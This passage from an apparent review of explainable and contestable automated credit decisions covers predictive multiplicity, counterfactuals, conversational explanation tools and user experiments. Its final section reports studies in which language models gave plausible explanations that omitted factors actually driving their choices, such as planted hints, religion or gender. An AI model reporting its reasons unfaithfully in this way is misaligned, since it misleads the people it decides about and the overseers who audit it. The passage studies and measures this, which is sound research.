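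A counterfactual is a poor way to find such mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) illustrates this with an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain level would have been enough, she can work out that her real ratio is already lower. But the bank could instead give her an equally true counterfactual about her savings, and she would not notice the mistake. Huang and Grote prefer a simpler remedy, in which the bank shows applicants their data, corrects any mistakes and runs the application again.

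If the bank does that, an applicant with a proven mistake hardly needs what-if access. It helps more earlier, when she is deciding whether a mistake is worth pursuing. With it, the man who needed a paid certificate to correct the age of his address in SCHUFA's file could first have checked whether the correction would change his score.

### A hundred equally good models

If all €9,000 is Ruth's own debt, the data is correct and she has to challenge how the model uses it. Developers make many choices that they cannot defend as the only right ones, such as which random numbers to start training with. Other choices would have produced models that are about as accurate overall but make different predictions for some individuals. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set.

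Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 38 approve Ruth while 62 refuse her. If approval is correct, the 62 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the 38 are wrong. Either way, the share of wrong models is at least

min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38.

The fourth theorem implies that if the bank in effect picked its model at random from equally good ones, it had at least a 38% chance of picking one that is wrong about Ruth. This bound reaches its maximum of 50% when the models split evenly. It assumes that her data are correct, since an error in her recorded debt could lead all 100 models to the same wrong answer.

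The bound does not mean that Ruth's refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong, and it does not show which models are wrong. If 62 models had approved her and 38 had refused, the bound would still be 0.38, but her case would be much stronger, because most models as good as the bank's would have approved her. The bank should therefore tell her what share of the models approved her and what share refused. Because only 38 approved her, a majority vote would also refuse her, which supports human review more than a reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the evidence that can justify a reversal, which seems too generous when most of the models agree with the bank.

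Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, use the same measure, which they call the conflict ratio. They recommend that a human take part in the decision when the ratio is high. They also tested how many models are needed. On a data set about US criminal defendants, 500 models found conflicting predictions for 48% of people, while a complete search of more than two million simple decision trees found them for 52%. Models all trained on the same sample missed many conflicts, so the training data had to be varied as well as the settings, for instance by resampling past cases. Because a set of models can miss conflicts, a ratio of zero is weak evidence that a decision is sound.

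The result also depends on which models count as equally good. In an experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues counted any model whose accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best one's, which was about 78%. A bank could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is worse than its own. But if the bank sets the margin, it can make it so narrow that hardly any disagreement between the models remains.

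Multiplicity may also be a smaller problem than these examples suggest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that disagreement can be much milder than the worst case. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes corrections that developers can use to reduce disagreement, with some loss of accuracy. Ruth would then lose her evidence, although the models could still be wrong about her.

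#### Who pays for the other models

Ruth cannot train the models herself because she doesn't have the records of past loans. Frohnapfel and colleagues want the provider of an AI system to supply a tool for measuring conflict, and the deployer to use it on each applicant. They base the provider's part on the AI Act, which requires information about accuracy for "specific persons". They concede that the deployer's part goes beyond the Act. Even the provider's part is uncertain, because the Act mentions groups alongside persons, so a provider might report only on groups. These duties do not start until December 2027.

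For the fairly simple models that many lenders use, the cost should be modest, because the provider trains the extra models once and running another applicant through them costs almost nothing. The cost may be much higher for large models, or if the bank must also check every alternative for fairness, an expense that Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge.

### Evidence from outside the model

Suppose, finally, that the data are right and all 100 models refuse Ruth. She can still give the bank information that the model does not use, such as that her employer has just made her job permanent. If 57% of people with her recorded data repay, but 75% of those who also have a permanent job do, the refusal was correct given what the bank knew at the time, but the new information makes it wrong.

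Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which they trace to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Under this principle, beliefs should take all available evidence into account. Their sixth theorem states that ideal predictions from more information never lead to more normatively wrong decisions on average.

The theorem holds for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose that 200 people have identical files and 130 of them, or 65%, will repay. A bank with a threshold of 60% approves them all and makes 70 mistakes. New information then splits them into two groups of 100, in which 59 and 71 people will repay. The bank refuses the first group, including 59 people who would have repaid, and approves the second, including 29 who will default. It now makes 88 mistakes.

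The bank is still better off. A threshold of 60% makes sense if a default costs 1.5 times as much as a lost good customer. On that scale, the bank's losses fall from 105 (70 defaults × 1.5) to 102.5 (59 lost good customers + 29 defaults × 1.5). The principle is therefore still good advice for the bank, but applying it to every applicant can leave more good borrowers without a loan.

The bank will rarely have a figure like 75% for the evidence an applicant brings, so Ruth has to explain why the new job makes a difference, and an employee has to judge whether she is right. Ruth will naturally mention only what helps her, but the principle covers all the evidence, so the employee may fairly ask whether she has taken on new debts since she applied.

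A counterfactual can help her decide what evidence to bring. Huang and Grote imagine that a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets can cause fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much. The counterfactual shows him which fact to mention, though it does not prove the prediction wrong. He also needs to know a good deal about iron, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers help people like him.

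### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders object that what-if access could let applicants game the model and competitors copy it. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early mathematical treatment of gaming, noted that organisations often cite the risk of gaming as a reason for keeping such systems secret, notably in credit scoring.

According to Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

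1. The model relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the bank wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that applicants can change to improve their chances.
3. The change is worth its cost to them.
4. It improves their score without making them better borrowers.

Ruth's request for €5,200 meets all four conditions. It costs her almost nothing and wins approval without making her any more likely to repay. Paying off debts fails the fourth because it makes her a safer borrower, and she cannot change her age. The danger is therefore greatest where the model is faulty, and the bank has its own reasons to fix those faults.

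Developers can also prepare for gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) presents a way to train models that accounts for how hard each input is to manipulate, so that decisions stay stable even when everyone knows the rules. The paper reports a test of the method in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Some unfairness may remain because, as Huang and Grote warn, privileged people are usually better placed to exploit what they learn about a model.

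The worry about copying is more serious, since someone with enough answers from a model can build an imitation of it. Huang and Grote would therefore limit the number of queries per person. But 1,000 refused applicants could pool ten answers each and have 10,000. The bank might see this as theft, although pooled answers could also reveal faults that no applicant would find alone, as the drivers' pooled records may have done in the case against Uber. For the riskiest uses, Stewart proposes having licensed representatives ask the questions for people, which would make copying harder.

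Cofone and Strandburg doubt many claims of trade secrecy. Secrecy serves the public only if developers could not otherwise recover their investment, and a company that builds a system to order for a government can include its costs in the price. They also recommend giving different audiences different information. For example, Ruth could get answers about her own case while an auditor examined the model.

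### Objecting to the bank's rules

All the evidence so far holds the bank to its own policy, but Ruth may object to the policy itself. She might think that the 60% threshold is too strict, or that a lender should ignore where people live. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such challenges aside, including those about discrimination.

A counterfactual is more useful here because it can support a complaint of discrimination, as it might have done for CK in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Huang and Grote argue that if the bank would have approved the loan had Ruth been a man, she may rely on that fact even if a smaller change, such as asking for €200 more, would also have reversed the decision.

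The bank is unlikely to volunteer it. Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the bank could pick only the harmless ones. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from other researchers, and they want applicants to choose the questions instead. Even then, a few queries may not be enough. A model might approve only white men, so that changing only Ruth's race or only her sex would make no difference. With *n* yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2^*n* − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. Ruth also cannot test a characteristic that the model does not use directly, even if her postcode serves as a substitute for it.

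The two papers also differ on what the evidence must show. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision, while Huang and Grote ask only whether the evidence shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. The strange effect of asking for €5,200 could meet that lower standard. Starting a review seems the right use for it, since a review costs the bank much less than a bad loan, and the reviewer can look for the evidence that Ruth lacks.

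#### Explanation or justification

If Ruth objects to the bank's rules, a better account of the model's calculations will not address her objection. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge has to give reasons that the parties can dispute, but nobody expects her to describe the firing of her neurons. In his view, technical explanations describe only the context of discovery and amount to a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the law on paper without helping the customer.

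In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) agree that people need to know a system's aims and values, but want this alongside the technical explanation. They propose that justifications should set out norms, include opposing arguments, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the two sides. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. For this system, one sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people, and another lists the ethical principles behind the system.

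It is better to keep both kinds of information. The bank could give a sound justification for refusing Ruth by citing her debts, even if her postcode had lowered the estimate, and only an account of what the model did would reveal this. Kolářová and Schmude also count it as an advantage that justifications make unfavourable decisions easier to accept, but if the decision is wrong, that is the sedative effect Metikoš warns about. They do insist that institutions, not the people affected, should be mainly responsible for checking decisions.

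### What fits in a letter

The bank could put much of this evidence in its first letter to Ruth: the data it used, its 57% estimate for her, the 60% threshold, and how many of the 100 models approved her. It could also state its lending policy and the reasons for it, which are largely the same for every customer. She could read all this without knowing what to ask for.

A letter can also list a few counterfactuals, and the Court of Justice has suggested that such a statement may be a sufficient explanation. But Ruth's own what-if questions depend on what she suspects, so she needs an exchange in which she can ask them. Software can answer these questions, and a conversational tool might help her phrase them.

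The applicant needs a person to assess her employer's letter, because the bank cannot list in advance every fact that might matter. She also needs a person to assess any objection to how the bank's policy applies to her, and to assess her proof that a debt is not hers unless the bank can check it automatically.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle Ruth to all three kinds of evidence. She has a clear right to see her data, and where Article 22(3) applies she may also express her point of view, which should cover facts like the new job. Her claim to what-if access is weaker, since the regulation does not mention it. Her claim to the other models' results looks weaker still since Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in October 2026 that people have no right to an explanation of how informative a score is. That is unfortunate, because the bank could report those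 results in one sentence and Ruth cannot work them out herself.

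## Experiments with explanations people can question

A tool that answered Ruth's what-if questions would be worth building only if she learned more from it than from a letter. Researchers have been testing such tools on volunteers for several years. People like asking questions and often find facts faster that way. There is mixed evidence that they understand a model better afterwards, and little sign that they make better decisions.

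### Why a conversation might work better

Much of this research draws on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. Miller concludes that people explain things to each other in conversation, and choose what to say according to what the listener wants to know. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually means why it happened instead of something else. Ruth may wonder why the bank refused her this year when it approved her last year, or why it refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary. The answer to the first question might be that her debts have grown, and to the second that the colleague has more savings. Whoever writes the bank's letter can answer both questions only by guessing them in advance.

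In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They explained the assault differently depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the fight. In another, people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme, as if people were giving less weight to the hours. A letter that lists fifteen factors may have the same effect.

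If Miller is right, people should understand more from less reading when they can ask for what they need. But his evidence comes mostly from conversations in which both sides want the listener to learn something, and a bank that expects a challenge may not want that.

Miller also warns against taking people's word that they have understood. He cites the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who proposed that the explainer should test the listener, in effect with new questions that she cannot answer by repeating what she has just heard. Few of the experiments below test people this way.

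### From a question to an answer

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built one of the best-known tools of this kind. If Ruth's bank used TalkToModel and she typed "What if my debts were €6,000?", it would work as follows:

1. A language model translates her question into a query in a small formal language: take Ruth's file, set the debts to 6,000, and compute the chance of repayment.
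2. The software runs the query on the bank's own model, which returns 68%.
3. The software inserts that number into a sentence that a programmer wrote beforehand.

If a user follows up with "And if I borrowed less?", the new query can refer back to the previous one. Other queries rank the inputs by importance, search for counterfactuals or look for patterns in the model's errors. When someone asks why the model made a prediction, the software computes several feature attributions. It then alters the inputs that each one ranks highest, and keeps the attribution whose top inputs change the prediction most.

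The translation step is the weak point. The best version of TalkToModel got the translation exactly right for 63.5% of test questions about credit records and 76.8% of those about diabetes. If it mistranslated Ruth's question, she could get a true answer to a question she had not asked. The prewritten sentences reduce this risk by repeating the query's conditions, so an attentive user can notice that the answer is about her income, not her debts.

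A general chatbot without access to the bank's model could also give Ruth a reason for the refusal, but it would be guessing. Newer tools have a language model explain the results of functions that analyse the model behind the decision. In SimXAI (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model chooses which of eleven functions to run and words the result freely. On two sets of test questions, 93.6% and 91.5% of its answers matched what the function had returned. Up to about one answer in twelve therefore contained something the result did not support, an error that prewritten sentences largely prevent. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that their test does not show whether the function's result was faithful to the model being explained.

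### Finding facts with the tool at hand

Slack and colleagues asked 45 health-care workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to answer ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five questions with TalkToModel and five with a dashboard of charts and menus. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

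With TalkToModel, the health-care workers attempted 86.2% of the questions and got 91.8% of those right, or about 79% of all questions. With the dashboard, they attempted 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right, or about 49% of all questions. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Almost half of the health-care workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions that required several clicks in the right order.

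People's preferences did not always match their performance. Of the health-care workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 54% of the specialists agreed, although they had correctly answered every question they attempted with it. One of them would almost always rather look at the data himself.

People without professional knowledge had more trouble with TalkToModel. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 30 lay participants, who answered 59.0% of questions about diabetes predictions correctly with the original tool. They answered 92.1% correctly when SimXAI handled the conversation, and 80% preferred that version. The model and the explanations were the same in both versions, so the gain came because SimXAI interpreted questions and worded answers better. A bank whose chatbot does these things poorly should therefore not expect similar results.

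In both experiments, people looked up facts with the tool in front of them. That is useful practice for someone checking a loan file, but the researchers had written the questions and made sure the tool could answer them. Ruth would have to think of the right question herself. Neither experiment included anything like a letter. Miller counts clicking on a chart as interaction too, so the dashboard users were already asking questions of a sort.

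### What people understand afterwards

A stricter test is whether people can predict what a model will do. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), users predicted the model's outputs before and after a dialogue, so the researchers could measure what each person had learned.

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) examined conversations with human experts who posed as an automated system. Participants saw fixed explanations of three neural networks that gave identical answers for different reasons, and had to pick the network that would do best on new data. Free conversation with the experts improved participants' self-rated comprehension, acceptance and trust. Because humans answered the questions, the study is better evidence for the human contact person in the Platform Work Directive than for a chatbot.

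*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison between a document and a dialogue. The researchers deliberately trained a model on too little data, so that it made noticeable mistakes in predicting bicycle rentals. All 42 participants saw charts of how each input affected the prediction. Some could also question an assistant built on a language model, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers on the same topics. Participants practised on sixteen cases, then took the tests without either kind of help.

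The two groups did about equally well. Those with the assistant answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for those with the fixed list. They identified 34% of the model's weak spots, compared with 31%, and their own predictions were very slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change this much, but that is too confident. For the questions about the model, their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 points in favour of the fixed list to 15 points in favour of the assistant. The charts may also have left participants little to ask about. Still, participants made only modest use of the help they had, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study and could earn a bonus for good predictions.

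#### Misreadings that survive a conversation

Some people do not ask because they think they already have the answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a fictional applicant for a higher credit-card limit. The participants read each explanation correctly if it contained what they wanted to know, but when that information was missing, they usually failed to notice and made up an answer. Several saw from a feature attribution that an input had counted against the applicant and concluded that he should increase it. That advice would be backwards for an input such as the number of recent loan applications.

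An ordinary conversational tool that answered each question with another chart often failed to correct these mistakes. It gave people correct new information but never told them that they had misread the first chart. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that says what an explanation cannot show and then provides one that can.

In an online test of the chatbot, 316 people each saw either feature attributions or curves showing how the prediction changes as one input varies. One group got only the explanation and a short note. A second group could also use a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third had the full version of the chatbot. Everyone then answered questions without the chatbot, and for some questions the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

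| Help | Answerable questions, attributions | Unanswerable questions, attributions | Unanswerable questions, curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies the missing explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

*Share of correct answers.*

This is good evidence that a well-designed dialogue can teach people something that lasts at least until the end of a session. Participants also got more of the answerable questions right, so they had not merely learned to say "cannot tell". But the three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanation to understand, and people who had misread it felt about as comfortable as those who had not.

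The experiment does not show that an applicant needs a chatbot, because the comparison group had only a short note. A better letter could warn readers about the most common misreadings. Xuan and colleagues argue that a full list of warnings would overload people, which is plausible, but they did not test such a list. They also required chatbot users to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which a bank could not require of its customers.

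### Whether people decide better

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people act as loan officers. Each participant judged ten applications alone, then saw an AI system's advice on each, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision. One group got only the advice. Four groups could also explore explanations of it, one through a dashboard and three through different kinds of conversation. In two kinds, participants chose from set questions, and in one of these the chatbot also referred to the reasons they had given for their initial decisions. In the third, participants talked freely with a chatbot based on GPT-4.

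| Help | Final decisions correct | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Held firm when right and the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Set questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Set questions, with the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| Free conversation | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

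The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The free conversation took almost three times as long as reading the advice alone. Its users abandoned nearly all the correct judgments that the AI contradicted, a significantly higher share than dashboard users did. However, with ten cases and 70% accuracy, each participant received at most three pieces of wrong advice, so the percentages in that column are based on few decisions per person.

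He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding, but they found no significant advantage over the dashboard in their tests. The free conversation did worst on a measure that compared the three inputs participants said mattered most to their own decision with the inputs that mattered most to the AI. This is a poor measure of understanding, since someone who knew what the AI relied on and sensibly disagreed would score badly. The dashboard and both versions with set questions made the AI seem significantly more understandable and predictable than advice alone did, with no significant difference among the three. The free conversation's gain over advice alone was not significant.

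Unlike a loan officer, Ruth has a strong reason to disagree with the bank, but she too must decide whether to accept the software's conclusion. If fluent answers lead people to give up correct judgments, some applicants with a good case may drop it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models would probably answer more accurately. They are also more persuasive, so it is hard to say whether over-reliance would fall or rise.

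### What legal experts found missing

The experiments so far tested whether explanations helped people use or understand a model. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether explanations would help a loan applicant who had been refused exercise her rights under the GDPR. They approached about thirty specialists in data protection and AI, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

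In the questionnaire, each expert played an in-house legal adviser at a bank. The bank's model, which was about 82% accurate, had refused two customers, only one of whom was really a high risk. Each expert saw three of four kinds of explanation for each customer.

| Explanation | Experts | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each input across all customers (global SHAP) | 9 | No | No |
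| Contribution of each input to this refusal (local SHAP) | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| Similar customers whom the model would approve (DiCE) | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| The rule behind the refusal and a rule for approval (LORE) | 4 | Divided between "no" and undecided | Opinions varied |

The experts found the explanations hard to understand, and one said this was true even for someone who had read a paper or two on the subject. The explanations left out details the experts wanted, such as the data behind the model, the score that counted as high risk and the weight of each input in the customer's own case. In two interviews, experts also asked for a justification of the decision. Some liked the counterfactuals from DiCE because a customer could check her data and learn how to improve her chances, but one did not see how the counterfactuals would help anyone assess the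 risk of discrimination.

The correctness of the refusal did not noticeably affect these judgments. One expert thought that a customer could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, and an interviewee cared more about an efficient procedure than about understandable rules. Both views fit the evidence from content moderation, where users who were given boilerplate reasons won millions of appeals.

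The table shows what lawyers may object to, but there were too few experts to show how many would. State and colleagues showed the experts fixed charts, tables and rules, and despite the study's title, they did not test a dialogue between a customer and a bank. They recommend some interactivity and a layered format, in which readers click for more detail. A tool like TalkToModel could supply the missing weights on request, but not the justification, because the bank's legal reasons are not in its model.

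### What makes a procedure seem fair

Explanations can make automated decisions seem fairer to the people affected. But Yurrita (2023) objects in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that most studies treat the explanation as an end in itself and ignore the right to contest. She wants explanations to also cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system.

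In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) examined explanations, human oversight and contestability in one experiment. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), contestability made the procedure seem fairer, but Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight did. People may see little value in an employee who watches over the software if they cannot put their case to anyone. Sarra similarly distinguishes intervening in a decision from hearing a challenge to it.

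If the mere offer of an appeal makes refusals seem fairer, though, it can also act as the sedative that Metikoš warns about.

### A trial with real refusals

None of these experiments involved people challenging a real decision about themselves. It therefore remains unknown whether refused applicants win more justified reversals after a dialogue than after a letter. A large lender or a benefits agency could find out by randomly dividing the people it refuses into three groups:

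- The first group gets a good letter with the applicant's data, the main reasons, answers to common questions and instructions for requesting a review.
- The second gets the same letter and a tool that answers questions by running the organisation's model on the applicant's file.
- The third gets the same letter and a conversation with a trained employee who can see the file and query the model.

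All three groups would have the same right to a review, and the reviewers would not know which group an applicant was in. The researchers would have to count everyone in a group, including those who never asked a question, because otherwise they would be comparing the most determined applicants in one group with everyone in another.

Independent assessors should check every reversal and, once the deadline for challenges has passed, a random sample of the refusals that stood. The success rate of challenges would be a poor measure, as it is for Facebook's removals. The assessors would need to contact the applicants in the sample, because a file does not show that a debt belongs to someone else. The organisation would correct any mistakes the assessors found. The trial should also record how many people unsuccessfully challenged correct refusals, how much time each group spent, and how often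 the tool and the employees gave false answers.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 5% of refusals are wrong, and that 20% of the people wrongly refused win a reversal after a letter and 30% after a dialogue. Justified reversals would rise from 1% to 1.5% of all refused applicants. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

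7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700 people.

A laboratory version could be much smaller. Researchers could give volunteers an invented life history and a loan file with a planted error, and see who gets the refusal reversed. Because every file would contain an error, about 290 people per group would be enough to distinguish a 20% reversal rate from a 30% one. But paid volunteers will examine the file because that is their task, so only the larger trial could show how many refused applicants would ask anything.

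## Explanations that convince but do not match the model

Any trial of explanations on real applicants would have to count false ones, which are hard to spot. If a bank blames an applicant's debts when her postcode lowered the score, she will probably believe it, because debts are a common reason to refuse a loan. To discover the error, someone has to change the postcode and run the model again. In similar tests, language models' explanations often left out facts that had changed the models' decisions. Methods for explaining other kinds of model can produce several conflicting accounts of one refusal.

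### Changing one fact and asking again

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. They asked 100 times, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

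| Version | Chose A | Chose B | Explanations citing age | Explanations citing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a man, B is a woman | 26% | 74% | 62% | 0% |
| A is a woman, B is a man | 70% | 30% | 72% | 0% |

If gender had been irrelevant, B would have won about 74% of the time in both versions. In one explanation, B wins for her problem-solving, and in the other, A wins for her experience. Each sounds reasonable on its own, and a real candidate would see only one of them.

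Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran similar tests on seven language models that made decisions on loans, job interviews and university places. In one test, they wrote each of 2,500 invented loan applications in two versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

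From the published effect and its significance level, one can estimate the counts:

- pairs with different decisions: about 350;
- approved only with the minority religion: about 220;
- approved only with the majority religion: about 130;
- pairs in which the model gave religion as a reason: 12.4% of the 350, or about 43.

If religion had no effect, the 220 and the 130 would be roughly equal. The surplus of about 90 shows that it had some effect. But many of the other pairs may have differed by chance, because a small change in wording can change the outcome of a borderline case. In those pairs, the model had no influence of religion to report. If religion made the difference in only 90 cases, the model may have mentioned it in almost half of them, much more than 12.4%.

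The test is lenient in that it counts a factor as mentioned even if the model's output describes it as irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast's often did with race. An applicant who reads that her background carried no weight may be worse informed than one who reads nothing about it.

Five of the seven models favoured women in loan decisions without giving gender as a reason, and five did so in hiring. Two approved more loan applications when the writing was formal. The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, so they changed only a small share of decisions, but for a lender with 100,000 applications a year that would be thousands of decisions.

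### How often models disclose what changed their answer

Most research uses exam questions instead of loans, with a planted hint as the cue. Researchers look only at the answers that the hint changed, since a model that ignored the hint has no reason to mention it. The disclosure rate is

explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed.

If a hint changes 80 answers and 20 of the explanations for those answers mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%. Careful studies also correct for answers that would have changed by chance.

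*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts earlier tests of whether language models disclose the hints that influence their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, swayed the models, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the hints. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, were longer than faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more faithful one.

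Young repeated the test on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The method is crude, but the gap is large, and a bank would normally send an applicant only the final answer.

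Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tested two recent but small models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Qwen3.5-9B admitted it 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12%. When they instructed the models to ignore the user's opinion, these rates fell to 1.9% and zero. The instruction may have made the hints less influential, but the rates cover only cases where a hint still changed the answer.

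Matton and colleagues also measured how strongly each fact in a question influenced the answer and how often the explanations cited it, then correlated the two, so that 1 means a perfect match. On 30 questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical cases, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. With so few questions, the ranking is uncertain. GPT-4o scored low partly because it declined to choose between a rich man and a poor one, citing the question's ambiguity, but often did choose once the researchers removed the references to the men's wealth. The influence missing from its explanation was probably a safeguard against prejudice.

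#### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with planted hints ignore what explanations do convey. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on similar cases. Suppose an observer gets 80% of the predictions right without the explanation and 86% with it. The explanation has then removed this share of the observer's errors:

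(0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the explanations reduced errors by 11% to 37%. The observers were other language models, and the cases covered topics such as income, health and staff turnover. A model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

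But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening, but when the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

These results are compatible with the low disclosure rates. Debts and income may decide most loan applications, and an explanation that cites them correctly is useful to someone who wants to reapply. But it can also leave out a religious preference that decides one case in thirty, which would make it a poor guide to discrimination. Mayne and colleagues did not find that gender or race were especially likely to cause misleading explanations in their income data, where education and occupation did so more often.

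Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not what happens inside it. This limitation matters less to an applicant than to a scientist. The applicant mainly needs to know whether the bank would have decided differently if she had been a man, and rerunning the model can show this. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, compares the stated reasons with the candidate's CV. This is a weaker check, because a reason can match the CV and still have played no part in the decision.

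### Several accounts of one refusal

Many lenders use scoring models that produce no text, so they need a separate method to explain them. SHAP, the feature attribution method that came first in the ranking by Sovrano and colleagues, compares the model's output with and without each input, for every possible set of the other inputs. With 16 inputs there are 2^15 = 32,768 such sets for each input, so the software usually tries only some of them. It leaves an input out by replacing its value with values from a sample of other people's records.

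That sample can change the result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the method twice on one refused loan, with the same model and the same data. The first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. The second gave savings, the state of the current account and credit history. The first list would lead an applicant to ask for a smaller loan, and the second would lead her to try to save. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP their highest grade for faithfulness on the assumption that the software calculates exact values, but this is often impractical for lenders with complex models.

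A lender could at least repeat the calculation and report the reasons that keep coming up. In one of Hwang's tests, a run on 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. At that rate, five runs would take about 50 seconds for each refused applicant.

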